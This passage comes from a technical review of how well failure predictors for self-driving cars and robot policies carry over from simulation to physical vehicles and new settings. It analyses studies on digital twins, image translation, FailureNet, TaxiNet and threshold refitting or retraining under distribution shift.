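(The simulated car's average speed is also given as 0.43 metres per second lower than the physical car's, which doesn't fit with its driving further in the same three seconds. One of the two figures probably has the wrong sign.)

The steering results show that a twin can be accurate in one respect and wrong in a closely related one. The physical car turns more sharply to the right than to the left. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the twin does not reproduce this difference because it was calibrated on right turns.

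Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed almost all of the actuation gap, as expected when a physical car does the driving, but the braking error grew. This may be because the car's position has to pass through the simulator before the brake command goes out. At the speeds in this test, an extra delay of about a tenth of a second would account for the five centimetres.

Yet more realistic movement barely improved the predictions. The camera system still failed all five hard runs, and its path differed from the real one by 3.55 metres, compared with 3.25 in full simulation and 0.30 with mixed reality. These figures are Fréchet distances, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. The depth-sensor system's two failures in vehicle-in-the-loop tests are also weak evidence of realism, because they happened in different places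 from the real ones.

To isolate the effect of perception more directly, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles in the hard scenario, so it no longer needed its depth sensor. The physical car then completed all eight runs instead of four, and the difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. They conclude that perception contributes more than actuation to differences in behaviour.

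That conclusion fits the results, but there were only four failures in 16 runs. If the two arrangements had the same failure rate, all four would fall among the eight physical runs about 4% of the time. The car also averaged only about 0.6 metres per second in the forward-driving test, and a delay or a misjudged turning radius would matter more at higher speeds. Lambertenghi and colleagues didn't vary the floor's friction or the battery's voltage, so the study doesn't show how much either contributes.

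These results suggest that camera-based predictors don't necessarily benefit from most of the gap being in perception. The simulated images looked equally artificial in the easy and hard scenarios, since only the obstacles' positions differed. An autoencoder trained on real images would probably have raised an alarm throughout both, although the car failed only in the hard one. In the second room, an alarm triggered by the unfamiliar background would have correctly predicted failure for the camera system but would have been a false alarm for the modular one, which drove there without failing. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested only the driving systems, so these claims about alarms are inferred from their results.

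Mixed reality still needs the physical car, the room and a tracking system, so it is also not a more realistic simulator in the ordinary sense. Its main benefit is that the tester avoids crashing into real obstacles. The virtual obstacles are sometimes misplaced. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the overlap between the outlines of real and virtual obstacles, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.90 for a single obstacle at 120 centimetres but only 0.29 for a pair at 160 centimetres, near the edges of the image. They recommend both kinds of hybrid test for evaluating failure predictors because researchers have assessed many leading ones only in simulators. They cite work by Ayerdi and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues as early steps.

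### Making simulated images look real

An easier way to narrow the perception gap is image-to-image translation, in which a neural network redraws each simulated frame to look like a photograph before the driving policy receives it. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) compared two well-known methods, pix2pix and CycleGAN.

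Both are generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a discriminator that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. This makes the output look realistic, but it doesn't ensure that a car or a lane marking stays where it was. To prevent such shifts, pix2pix trains on matched pairs and penalises the average pixel difference between the generated image and the correct one. In this study, each pair was a real photograph and a map labelling its contents.

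CycleGAN doesn't need matching pairs of simulated and real images. It trains one generator, G₁, to turn simulated images into realistic ones, and another, G₂, to do the reverse. For a simulated image x, training penalises the difference between x and G₂(G₁(x)), the image translated there and back. This discourages G₁ from erasing a car, for example, because the original would then be hard to recover.

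Lambertenghi and Stocco tested the translations on two tasks. For vehicle detection, they used real images from KITTI and simulated copies of the same scenes. For lane keeping, they hand-matched 197 simulated and real images from the Donkey Car study and ran DAVE-2 on them. They saved each translation network at three stages of training and recorded the driving system's errors, its confidence and the parts of the image it relied on.

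Translating simulated images to look more realistic helped make errors on them resemble errors on real images, but not reliably. In vehicle detection, only the most fully trained CycleGAN produced images on which the detector's errors were statistically similar to those on real images. In lane keeping, three of the six translation networks achieved this similarity.

The result for confidence matters more to a failure predictor. For lane keeping, confidence was based on Monte Carlo dropout, the uncertainty score that Stocco and colleagues used to select physical tests. In both tasks, plain simulated images gave confidence values at least as close to the real-world ones as any translation network did. Lambertenghi and Stocco conclude that confidence is a poor measure of translation quality. The result also suggests that an alarm threshold tuned on translated images could be wrong on real ones,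 even if the policy steers almost identically on both. They didn't test whether low confidence predicted errors, so the ranking of images by confidence might still carry over.

### Can image quality show whether the translation worked?

Lambertenghi and Stocco compared 13 measures of image quality with the behaviour of the driving systems. Some measures compare whole collections of images, and others compare a generated image with its real counterpart. The second kind gave inconsistent results. For example, peak signal-to-noise ratio is higher when the pixels of two images match more closely. Higher ratios correlated with smaller errors in lane keeping with CycleGAN (−0.33 to −0.45), but with larger errors in vehicle detection with pix2pix (0.30 to 0.35).

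Lambertenghi and Stocco's task-specific measure performed best. They trained a network to label every pixel, then checked only whether the most important class, vehicles or road, was in the same place in both images. The measure's correlation with the driving system's errors was between 0.15 and 0.57 across the two tasks. Its correlation with the difference in confidence was never above 0.21, so it accounted for less than 5% of the variation in that difference. A developer therefore can't use this measure to tell whether an uncertainty score will behave normally on translated images.

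All these tests used single images, and errors on single images are a poor guide to failures on the road. Stocco and colleagues explain that with such tests one can't trace how small errors add up to a failure. Suppose two networks each steer two degrees wrong on every image, but one alternates between left and right while the other always errs left. Their mean squared errors are identical, but only the second network keeps steering its car towards the edge of the road.

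In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola and colleagues trained two versions of each of three lane-keeping networks, one on plain simulated images and one on images translated with CycleGAN. They measured steering errors on recorded images, then let each network drive 25 random roads in the Donkey Car's digital twin. Both versions of Chauffeur had a mean squared error of 0.07, but the plain version completed 18 roads and the translated version 23. With so few roads, part of that difference could be chance. The plain version of DAVE-2 had a larger error (0.08) than Chauffeur's plain version but completed more roads (21).

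This is also a problem for predictors trained to forecast steering errors, such as the one by Hecker and colleagues. A predictor that forecasts those errors well may still not warn before the car leaves the road.

### When simulators disagree

Simulators may differ from reality in different ways. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg and colleagues took a pedestrian detection system that other researchers had tested in PreScan, an industrial simulator, and moved it to another, Pro-SiVIC. According to Biagiola and colleagues, the results showed low agreement, with different safety violations in the two simulators. They also cite Amini and colleagues, who found that repeated runs of the same test often give different results within each of two widely used open-source simulators.

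Biagiola and colleagues propose combining simulators, which they call digital siblings. They used BeamNG, which models a vehicle as points connected by springs so that its body can bend, and Udacity's simulator, which treats the vehicle as rigid. Their method predicts which kinds of road will cause failures:

1. Search for difficult roads in each simulator, then run every road in both.
2. Group the roads by their number of turns and their sharpest curvature.
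3. For each group, calculate the share of roads on which the car failed in each simulator, p₁ and p₂.
4. Multiply them to get the combined prediction, p = p₁ × p₂.

They then ran all the roads in the digital twin. On one group of roads with three turns, the car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so the combined prediction was zero. The car didn't fail in the twin either.

The combination's correlation with the twin's failure rates ranged from 0.42 to 0.71 across the six networks. The published correlations average 0.55 for the combination, 0.54 for BeamNG alone and 0.47 for Udacity alone. So the combination was hardly better than BeamNG alone, but a tester wouldn't know in advance that BeamNG was the better simulator. When Biagiola and colleagues used the car's distance from the lane centre instead of its failures, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation than the combination for all six networks.

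More realistic images didn't improve the predictions. The combination's correlations were 0.57 to 0.71 with plain simulated images and 0.42 to 0.46 with translated ones. The lower correlations may be partly because the networks trained on translated images drove better on the random roads, which would leave fewer failures to predict.

Multiplying the two shares also favours avoiding false alarms over catching failures. If the car never fails in one simulator, the combined prediction is zero, however often it fails in the other. Biagiola and colleagues chose this rule because physical tests are expensive and testers can repeat only a few. For a safety check, it could make more sense to use 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is high if the car fails often in either simulator. The method predicts failures for types of road before any driving takes place, so it can't give warnings during a drive.

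### Training a predictor on staged failures

Researchers can avoid the simulator by using small physical cars, which can crash without hurting anyone. In *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure*, Buckman, Sreeram and colleagues (2023) collected failures in the MiniCity, a model town with 1:10 scale self-driving cars, and used them to train FailureNet, a predictor that runs at an intersection and warns other traffic about a dangerous vehicle.

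FailureNet uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to estimate whether a vehicle has a fault. A motion-capture system supplies the vehicle's position and direction twice a second. Because the network doesn't use camera images, it can detect actuation problems that leave those images looking normal. The researchers staged four kinds of failure: disturbances added to the steering and speed, lane markings detected in the wrong place, driving at 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.3, and reckless driving by a human with a remote control.

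They collected over three hours of driving and compared three kinds of recurrent network (LSTM, GRU and CfC) with simpler methods. They first tested the methods on validation data, then ran them live in the same town. The detection rates here are averages over the four kinds of failure.

| Predictor | False alarms: validation | False alarms: live | Failures detected: validation | Failures detected: live |
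|---|---|---|---|---|
| FailureNet with LSTM | 0.9% | 16% | 98% | 83% |
| FailureNet with CfC | 0.5% | 13% | 96% | 82% |
| FailureNet with GRU | 0.5% | 5% | 96% | 74% |
| Network without memory | 1.6% | 12% | 97% | 71% |
| Speed limit | 0.6% | 0% | 48% | 77% |

The increase in false alarms is a greater concern than the overall live accuracy of 84% that Buckman and colleagues emphasise for the LSTM and CfC versions. If 2% of cases were failures, 69% of the LSTM version's alarms would be correct at its validation detection and false-alarm rates, but only about 10% at its live rates.

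This drop happened without any change of town or type of vehicle. One difference is that two cars drove in the live tests, but only one during data collection. The validation results may also overstate the network's performance. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping sequences, which would have made validation too easy if similar sequences ended up in both the training and validation data.

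The staged failures also changed. The simple speed limit caught 0.3% of the reckless human driving in the validation data and 98% in the live tests, presumably because the human drove much faster in the live tests. That explains most of the speed limit's improvement. It still missed 92% of the failures caused by misplaced lane markings, which don't affect speed. It raised no false alarms in the live tests, but these included only three minutes of ordinary driving.

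Buckman and colleagues trained on physical cars from the start, so their results don't show whether a predictor can transfer from simulation to a physical vehicle, or from one town to another. Moving to full-size cars would be a further step. In *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars*, Li, Auerbach and Okhrin (2024) point out that research on small-scale cars mostly aims to improve how those cars drive rather than to transfer the methods to full-size ones.

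## Do predictors fail under the same shifts that make the driving policy fail?

Predictors often get worse under the same shifts that make the driving policy fail, but not by the same amount, and how well they do depends on what causes the new failures. A predictor can warn of failures that come with strange images, as in a snowstorm, even in conditions its developers never tested. It will probably miss a failure that has a new cause if the images look ordinary. In most direct measurements, error detection gets worse as accuracy falls, although by how much varies, and one study found that it improved in artificial rain.

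### What has to stay the same

A score keeps its meaning in a new setting if the chance of failure at each value of the score, P(failure | score), stays the same. For example, if a score of 0.8 preceded a failure 30% of the time in the source setting, it should do so 30% of the time in the target setting.

This condition may not hold even under a covariate shift, where each image is as dangerous as before, because many different images share a score. Suppose that most images scoring 0.8 show crowded junctions in one city and tree shadows in another, and that the policy fails on 30% of the junction images but only 2% of the shadow images. A score of 0.8 then corresponds to a much lower failure rate in the second city.

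A predictor can rank cases after a shift if higher scores still mean more risk. An alarm with a fixed threshold also needs the scores of safe cases to stay the same, because otherwise its false alarm rate changes.

The false alarm guarantee from conformal calibration doesn't necessarily hold when conditions shift. In this method, a developer sets the alarm threshold from the scores of recorded successful runs, which guarantees a false alarm rate of at most, say, 5%. The proof assumes that new runs are statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which uses this method for learned robot policies, limits the guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions and relies on experiments for everything else.

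This invented example illustrates the different ways a shift can do harm. In the source setting, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for safe cases and 2 for failing cases. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.64. The AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, where 2 is the difference between the means and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

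| What changes | False alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (source setting) | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Failures have a new cause, with an average score of 0.5 | 5% | 13% | 0.64 |
| Half the safe cases look strange, with an average score of 2 | 35% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Failures look exactly like safe cases | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |

If a shift raises every score by the same amount, the ranking is unchanged and only the threshold is wrong. The Donkey Car results are similar in that uncertainty was higher on the physical car, but ranking by uncertainty was still partly useful. SelfOracle's LSTM had a threshold that was too high, so it detected very few failures despite a good AUROC.

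A new cause of failure does more damage and is harder to notice. The false alarm rate stays at 5%, so a developer who can observe only safe driving in the target setting would see nothing wrong. If half the failures still have the old cause, the detection rate is about 38% and the AUROC is 0.78. Rahman and colleagues' alarm also became worse at ranking failures above safe images when it moved from BDD to KITTI, but their results don't show whether new kinds of failure or strange-looking safe images caused the drop.

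The example also shows how strict the condition on P(failure | score) is. If 5% of cases are failures, a score at the threshold corresponds to a 16% chance of failure in the source setting. After every score has risen by 1, the same score corresponds to a 2.5% chance. If the score curves instead stay the same but failures become four times as common, that score corresponds to a 47% chance. So the condition breaks whenever the policy fails more often in the same ways, even though the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the AUROC don't change.

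A target setting that mixes several conditions adds another complication. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that is perfect within every condition but poor overall. It equals 4 times the number of the condition, plus 1 if the case is a failure. Safe cases in condition 1 therefore score 4 and failing ones 5, while in condition 2 they score 8 and 9. If half the cases in each condition are failures, the pooled AUROC is

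AUROC = ½ + ½ · (q₁² + q₂² + … + q_K²),

where q₁ to q_K are the shares of the K conditions. It is 0.75 for two equally common conditions and 0.53 for fifteen, because a safe case in a high-numbered condition outscores a failing one in a low-numbered condition. Earlier examples showed how pooling can inflate an AUROC, and here it does the opposite. A low AUROC across a mixture of rain, fog and night driving might only mean that the score has a different normal level in each.

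### Do the policy and the predictor share blind spots?

One reason to expect the policy and the predictor to fail together is that developers usually train them on the same images. If those images contain no tram tracks, the policy hasn't learned to ignore tram tracks and the predictor hasn't learned that they cause trouble.

Predictors that use the policy's internal signals rely on the same features as the policy. If the policy's early layers produce the same output for a painted line and a tar-filled crack, any score computed from the later layers must also be the same for both. Ensembles avoid relying on a single set of features, but members trained on the same images may all learn to make the same mistake.

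The usual answer is that a predictor only needs to detect that a road is unfamiliar, not be able to drive on it. On this view, the gap in the training data that harms the policy helps the predictor, for example when snow raises an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Some evidence suggests that more harmful shifts are easier to detect. *Scale-Dropout* (2023) measured how often an uncertainty score flagged altered photographs as unfamiliar. With one classification network, the lowest rate was 29.5%, for a change in brightness that reduced accuracy by 6.9%. The highest rate was for an alteration that reduced accuracy by 78.9%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives a theoretical result that a monitor needs fewer samples to detect deterioration when the shift does more harm to the model.

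However, both results concern whole sets of cases, not single failures. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) shows why the difference matters. One of its scores measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. This score was bad at picking out errors among familiar images and among altered ones. It did better on a mixture of the two because it separated the altered images from the familiar ones, and the network made more errors on the altered images.

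Three kinds of scene help to show where the argument and the reply hold.

#### Harmless novelty

A car can drive past a newly painted building or an unusual billboard without trouble, but a novelty score may still raise an alarm. The shared-blind-spot argument doesn't apply here, because there is no failure to miss.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, intended to compare harmful and less harmful changes. They tested OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on simulated tasks, changing only the images. The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with unaltered images, in 17% of attempts when a black rectangle covered part of the view, and in all 100 attempts when the colours were changed. The colour change isn't a clear case of harmless novelty, because the robot did better with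 it than with unaltered images, and Mahato and Ren don't explain why. They also don't report how often their alarm sounded under the colour change, which a test of harmless novelty needs.

Novelty scores don't even reliably measure novelty. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict patients' survival from medical images, after changes in how the images were acquired. In some settings, familiar cases scored as more novel than unfamiliar ones.

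#### Danger that looks familiar

A policy can also fail on scenes its training data covered well. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. A car built for Europe may encounter a Chinese sign, which its designers did not plan for, or a rare European sign that appeared in very few training images. It may also misread a sign that the training data covered adequately, because of how the developers configured the training. A novelty score is likely to flag the Chinese sign but not the misread one, because the misread sign is familiar.

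Whether danger looks unusual depends on the traffic situation. In a highway simulator, De Vita and colleagues found that an autoencoder separated safe driving from imminent collisions almost perfectly when vehicles were merging (AUROC 0.999), but did much worse at intersections. They attribute the merging result to how different safe driving and imminent collisions look during merging. At an intersection, a car about to be hit may be moving much like one that crosses safely.

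A classifier trained on past errors can do better here, but only if its examples include the same kind of mistake.

#### A slippery road that looks dry

Thin ice can leave the camera image unchanged. A score computed from that image must then be the same with or without ice, so no amount of training data or choice of threshold can separate the two cases.

A camera-based predictor can at best output the average risk for an image. Suppose a policy fails on a certain bend 1% of the time when it is dry and 60% of the time when it is icy, and the camera image looks the same either way. If the bend is icy one day in 50, the average risk is 2.2%, and a perfect camera-based predictor would output 2.2% every day. In a colder town where an identical-looking bend is icy one day in four, the correct output for the same image would be about 16%. This isn't a covariate shift, because the failure rate for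 a given image has changed. A predictor tuned in the warmer town would greatly underestimate the risk in the colder one.

A predictor could distinguish the two roads using a thermometer or a wheel-slip sensor. It could also use a record of how the car responded to its last few steering commands, although by then the car may have begun to slide.

### A detector for failures on the runway

*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) tested a failure classifier for a taxiing aircraft in places the classifier hadn't trained on. The classifier performed well in general but shared a blind spot with the controller. The aircraft was a simulated Cessna with a camera on its right wing. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it from each image, and a simple formula converts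 those estimates into a steering command. Failure means leaving the runway.

Gupta and colleagues labelled the training images automatically with reachability analysis, a method for finding every starting position from which a system will end up somewhere it shouldn't:

1. Describe the aircraft's state by its distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. Divide the range of each into 101 values, which gives about 1.03 million states.
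2. Render the camera image for each state in a flight simulator, run TaxiNet on it and record the steering command.
3. Use the equations of motion, with a constant speed of 5 metres per second, to calculate where the aircraft will go from each state over the next eight seconds.
4. For each state x, calculate V(x) = min l(x(τ)), the smallest value of l along the path. Here x(τ) is the aircraft's state at time τ, and l is the distance to the runway's edge, counted as negative outside it.
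5. Label the image as a failure if V(x) is zero or less, because the aircraft will then leave the runway.

In practice, they solve an equation that gives V for all states together instead of following a million separate paths.

The label depends on what the aircraft will eventually do, not on the size of TaxiNet's estimation error. Gupta and colleagues also tried labelling images by error size and got different labels for some images, because the aircraft recovered from some large errors, while some small ones built up until it left the runway.

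They repeated the analysis for three runways, at 9 am and 9 pm, under clear and overcast skies. They trained a classifier on 240,000 labelled images, 20,000 from each of these 12 conditions. They then tested it at 5 pm on the same three runways and at two new airports. TaxiNet was the same throughout.

The published results give detection rates and accuracy but no false alarm rates. Accuracy is a weighted average of the detection rate and the share of safe images that the classifier correctly passes. If accuracy is higher than the detection rate, the false alarm rate must be less than 100% minus the accuracy. If accuracy and the detection rate are almost equal, the false alarm rate must be close to 100% minus the accuracy, unless nearly all the cases are failures.

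| Airport | In the training data? | Detection rate | Accuracy | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses Lake | Yes, at other times | 92% | 96–97% | at most 4% |
| Atlanta | Yes, at other times | 96–97% | 98% | at most 2% |
| Eielson | Yes, at other times | 93–94% | 98% | at most 2% |
| Newark | No | 94–96% | 96–97% | at most about 4% |
| San Francisco | No | 90–91% | 90–91% | about 10% |

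The classifier transferred to Newark with hardly any loss in performance. At San Francisco it detected nearly as many failures as at Moses Lake, but the false alarm rate was more than twice as high as at any of the familiar airports. Gupta and colleagues don't say how often TaxiNet failed at each airport, so we can't compare the classifier's drop in performance with TaxiNet's.

The classifier learned some quite specific patterns. It flagged daytime images taken near the edge of the runway, where TaxiNet often fails, but not a matching night image, where the runway lights help TaxiNet estimate its position. It also flagged markings that TaxiNet confuses with the centreline.

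One test runway had yellow lines, which also confused TaxiNet. The classifier predicted these failures poorly, and Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the training runways having no yellow lines. They show an example but give no detection rate for these failures.

The high averages in the table can hide such a weakness. Suppose 4% of the failures at an airport come from yellow lines, and the classifier detects 13% of those and 94% of the rest. Its overall detection rate would still be 91%. A novelty score might have flagged the yellow lines because they were new, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test one based on the images alone.

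They tested an ensemble of five versions of TaxiNet, trained from different random starting points. In some states all five gave the same wrong estimate, so the ensemble gave no warning. In others their estimates differed although the aircraft was safe. This supports the shared-blind-spot argument, at least for networks of the same design, but contrasts with the lane-keeping results of Grewal and colleagues, where ensembles performed best. The taxiing comparison is weaker evidence than the lane-keeping results because it shows only a map of the ensemble's alarms for one setting, with no detection rate.

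The labels also assume that the aircraft moves exactly as the equations describe. On an icy runway, an image labelled safe could lead to a failure, and the classifier would have learned the wrong label.

A correct alarm helps only if the response is fast enough. In this study, each flagged image reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second. At 25 images per second, stopping would take 20 seconds. In one test condition, the share of states from which the aircraft left the runway fell from 25.75% to 18.24%, a much smaller improvement than one might expect from a detection rate above 90%.

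### Does error detection get worse as accuracy falls?

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the best-known early measurements in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They tested image classification networks on photographs altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Stronger alterations lowered accuracy and raised calibration error. Using unaltered images to adjust the networks' confidence helped with mild alterations but not with strong ones. Ensembles performed best, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

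The researchers also showed images without digits to networks trained on handwritten digits. Most of the methods still produced confident answers, which suggests that uncertainty does not reliably rise on unfamiliar inputs.

A network's calibration can get much worse while its errors still have lower confidence than its correct answers, though. This could happen if its accuracy dropped from 90% to 60% while its average confidence stayed at 90%. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* later measured this ranking directly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that Ovadia and colleagues also used. It found that every kind of score became consistently worse at picking out errors on altered images.

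Recent results from robotics are similar. Mahato and Ren trained a classifier on OpenVLA's internal signals to recognise the last steps before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.972 on attempts with the black rectangle, which it had trained on. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when they shifted the image to imitate a shaking camera, without retraining the classifier. The 0.972 is probably too high, because the training and test attempts began from identical positions. The classifier may also be partly detecting how far the task had progressed, since the comparison is between early and late steps of failed attempts.

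The classifier provides some evidence against the strongest version of the shared-features argument. The robot's actions hardly helped to predict failure. A score of how much they varied under small changes to the image had an AUROC of 0.496, but the same network's internal signals contained information about the coming failure. A policy can therefore produce bad actions even when its features distinguish dangerous moments from safe ones.

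Despite the high AUROC, the alarm went off an average of 3.32 times per attempt with a threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since the robot often failed on unaltered images too.

In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained the networks on either Cityscapes, a collection of real images, or VIPER, a simulated one, and tested them on the other. This shift is close to the change from simulation to reality that a driving failure predictor would face. They compared 39 ways of estimating uncertainty, including Monte Carlo dropout and averaging predictions over flipped copies of an image, and found that failure detection and calibration both became much worse after the shift.

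Smith and Ferrie's measure of failure detection exaggerates how much worse the uncertainty scores become at ranking images by error. It is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which plots the average error of the remaining images as the system rejects more of the uncertain ones. If a new dataset doubles every image's error, the area doubles too, even if the score ranks the images exactly as well as before. The published losses in failure detection therefore reflect both worse labelling and any change in the ranking. When Smith and Ferrie compared each method with the network's plain confidence on the same data, which removes part of this effect, a change of dataset caused no more variation than a change of network design.

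By contrast, Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, found that networks' accuracy fell as the weather got worse, but the quality of their uncertainty estimates barely changed in fog and improved in rain. They trained the networks on ordinary Cityscapes images and tested them on versions with artificial fog or rain. They measured the quality of the estimates partly by the share of wrongly labelled pixels that the networks flagged as uncertain.

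This is evidence that accuracy can drop without an equal drop in error detection, but the test is lenient. Landgraf and colleagues set the threshold at each image's median uncertainty, so half the pixels always count as uncertain. If fog raises uncertainty everywhere, the threshold rises with it, whereas a fixed threshold would produce more false alarms. An uninformative score would still flag 50% of the wrong pixels. In the altered weather, the more accurate of their two networks flagged just over 60%, which left little room for fog to make its ranking worse. The less accurate network flagged about 85%.

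The networks already differed in this way before any shift. On ordinary Cityscapes images, with the larger of two model sizes and an eighth of the labels, the network that scored 0.840 for accuracy flagged only 59% of its wrong pixels, while the one that scored 0.829 flagged 84%. Replacing a driving policy's perception network with a slightly more accurate one could make perception errors harder to detect, even in the same setting.

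A shift can also affect the choice between predictors. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared four confidence scores for one photograph classifier under 15 types of alteration. The classifier's error rate ranged from 24.7% for slightly changed brightness to 93.0% for the heaviest impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels. When they grouped the alterations into four families, one score won in every family in 15 of 18 pairwise comparisons, and on separate test images it stayed ahead in any mixture of the families. When they treated the 15 types separately, one score won under every type in 14 comparisons. Ten of those winners stayed ahead in any mixture, three results were inconclusive, and one winner fell behind by at least 0.05 AUROC in some mixtures. So a choice based on varied conditions was fairly stable when only their proportions changed. The result doesn't cover alterations that were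 missing from the test.

The harm also depends on how far the conditions change. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026), which studied fault detection in radio signals, found that the drop in AUROC from familiar to shifted data grew with the severity of the shift. The driving results are less regular, since in Rahman and colleagues' four transfers between KITTI and BDD, the alarms lost the least AUROC where the detectors lost the most accuracy.

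In the worked example, suppose that half the failures in a new setting come from heavy rain and have an average score of 3, while the other half and all the safe cases score as before. The policy fails more often, but the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.95 because the additional failures are easy to recognise. If they have an average score of 0.5 instead, the AUROC falls to 0.78. The policy's accuracy could drop by the same amount in both cases, so a developer can't tell from that drop whether the AUROC has risen or fallen.

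## Can a predictor be adapted to a new setting before failures occur there?

A developer can use data from safe driving in the target setting to keep an alarm from sounding too often, but not to measure how many failures it will miss. That requires examples of failures, or at least of errors that could have led to one. A company entering a new city has plenty of uneventful driving and few failures, so it needs methods that work with unlabelled data or a handful of labels.

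### Refitting the threshold

The easiest method is to let the policy drive in the target setting with a safety driver on board, record the predictor's scores during failure-free driving, and set the threshold so that only 5% of those scores exceed it. Grewal and colleagues also set their thresholds from ordinary driving, but only in sunny weather in simulation.

The earlier worked example shows what refitting can fix. Its scores average 0 for safe cases and 2 for failing ones, and the original threshold is 1.64.

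| What changes in the target setting | False alarms and detection, old threshold | Refitted threshold | False alarms and detection, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 1 | 26% and 91% | 2.64 | 5% and 64% |
| Half the safe cases look strange, with an average score of 2 | 35% and 64% | 3.28 | 5% and 10% |
| Failures have a new cause, with an average score of 0.5 | 5% and 13% | 1.64 | 5% and 13% |

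Refitting fixes the first problem completely. In the second case, it stops the false alarms but also loses most of the detections, and in the third it changes nothing. The developer can't tell these cases apart because the false alarm rate is 5% in all three.

The safe drives also have to resemble later driving. A threshold refitted during a dry week may be wrong on the first wet day.

### Retraining on images that caused false alarms

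Moving the threshold can't improve the ranking, but retraining the predictor might. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, update SelfOracle's autoencoder so that it stops raising alarms on scenes the policy handles well. An autoencoder needs no labels, so the car can collect its training images as it drives. The method leaves the driving policy alone and works as follows:

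1. Pick out every image whose reconstruction error is above the threshold.
2. Check how the policy was doing at that moment, using either its Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty or the car's distance from the centre of the road.
3. If the uncertainty was low, or the car was close enough to the centre (within 0.5 metres on the Jungle track and 1.5 on the other two), treat the alarm as probably false and store the image.
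4. Retrain the autoencoder with the stored images, giving more weight to those it reconstructed badly.
5. Calculate a new threshold and replace the old predictor.

The weighting changes what the autoencoder minimises in step 4. Instead of the plain sum of the errors eᵢ, it minimises

w₁·e₁ + w₂·e₂ + … + w_N·e_N,

where the weight wᵢ of each image grows with its error before retraining. An earlier version of the method copied the badly reconstructed images and threw away some of the others. That made the training set larger when there were many false alarms, and it disturbed the autoencoder's results on familiar images more.

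Stocco and Tonella tested this with DAVE-2 on SelfOracle's three simulated tracks. They retrained on images from sunny laps, then counted false alarms in further sunny laps and failures detected in rain. They kept the old threshold, so the results don't include the effect of step 5. The table shows averages over the three tracks for retraining on images selected by uncertainty. The detection rates are for alarms three seconds before a failure.

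| Numbers used to encode each image | Training loss | False-alarm frames in sunshine | Failures detected in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pixel error | 156 → 63 | 66% → 67% |
| 4 | Pixel error | 152 → 27 | 81% → 91% |
| 8 | Pixel error | 162 → 14 | 83% → 95% |
| 16 | Pixel error | 154 → 16 | 88% → 95% |
| 16 | Variational | 149 → 11 | 73% → 91% |

False alarms fell by 60% to 93%, and detection improved in all but two cases. Both exceptions were on the Jungle track, where detection fell from 36% to 32% with one of the smallest autoencoders and from 59% to 56% with a larger one. Selecting the images by distance from the centre instead lowered detection with the smaller autoencoder to 28%.

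The improvement in rain is surprising because the autoencoder trained on more sunny images and the threshold didn't change. If the rainy drives were the same before and after retraining, the autoencoder's error on some rainy images must have risen. Retraining may have made it fit sunny roads more closely and everything else less well.

The published AUROCs also improved, from 0.84 to 0.95 for the autoencoder in the last row of the table, but they add little to the detection and false alarm rates. Nearly all of them fit (1 + d − f) / 2, where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. On the Jungle track, for example, that autoencoder detected 84% of failures after retraining and raised no false alarms, and its AUROC is given as 0.92, which is exactly (1 + 0.84) / 2. The values fit this formula because they were computed from yes-or-no alarms instead of from the scores, so they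 don't measure how well the scores separate failures from normal driving at other thresholds.

A bigger limitation is that both sets of sunny laps came from the tracks and weather in the original training data. The experiment shows that retraining can fix gaps in a predictor's training data from its source setting. It doesn't include a new track or a new kind of weather that the policy can handle, and it doesn't measure false alarms during safe driving in rain.

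### Learning to accept danger

Retraining can also teach a predictor to treat dangerous conditions as normal. Stocco and Tonella warn that a predictor may fail to raise true alarms if it generalises to hazards the driving policy can't handle. Their experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because they kept rain out of the retraining images.

A car in daily use would have no such protection. Suppose the policy drives safely through light rain, and the method stores the images as false alarms. After retraining on them, the autoencoder reproduces raindrops well. Its error may then also be low in heavy rain, even though the policy still fails there.

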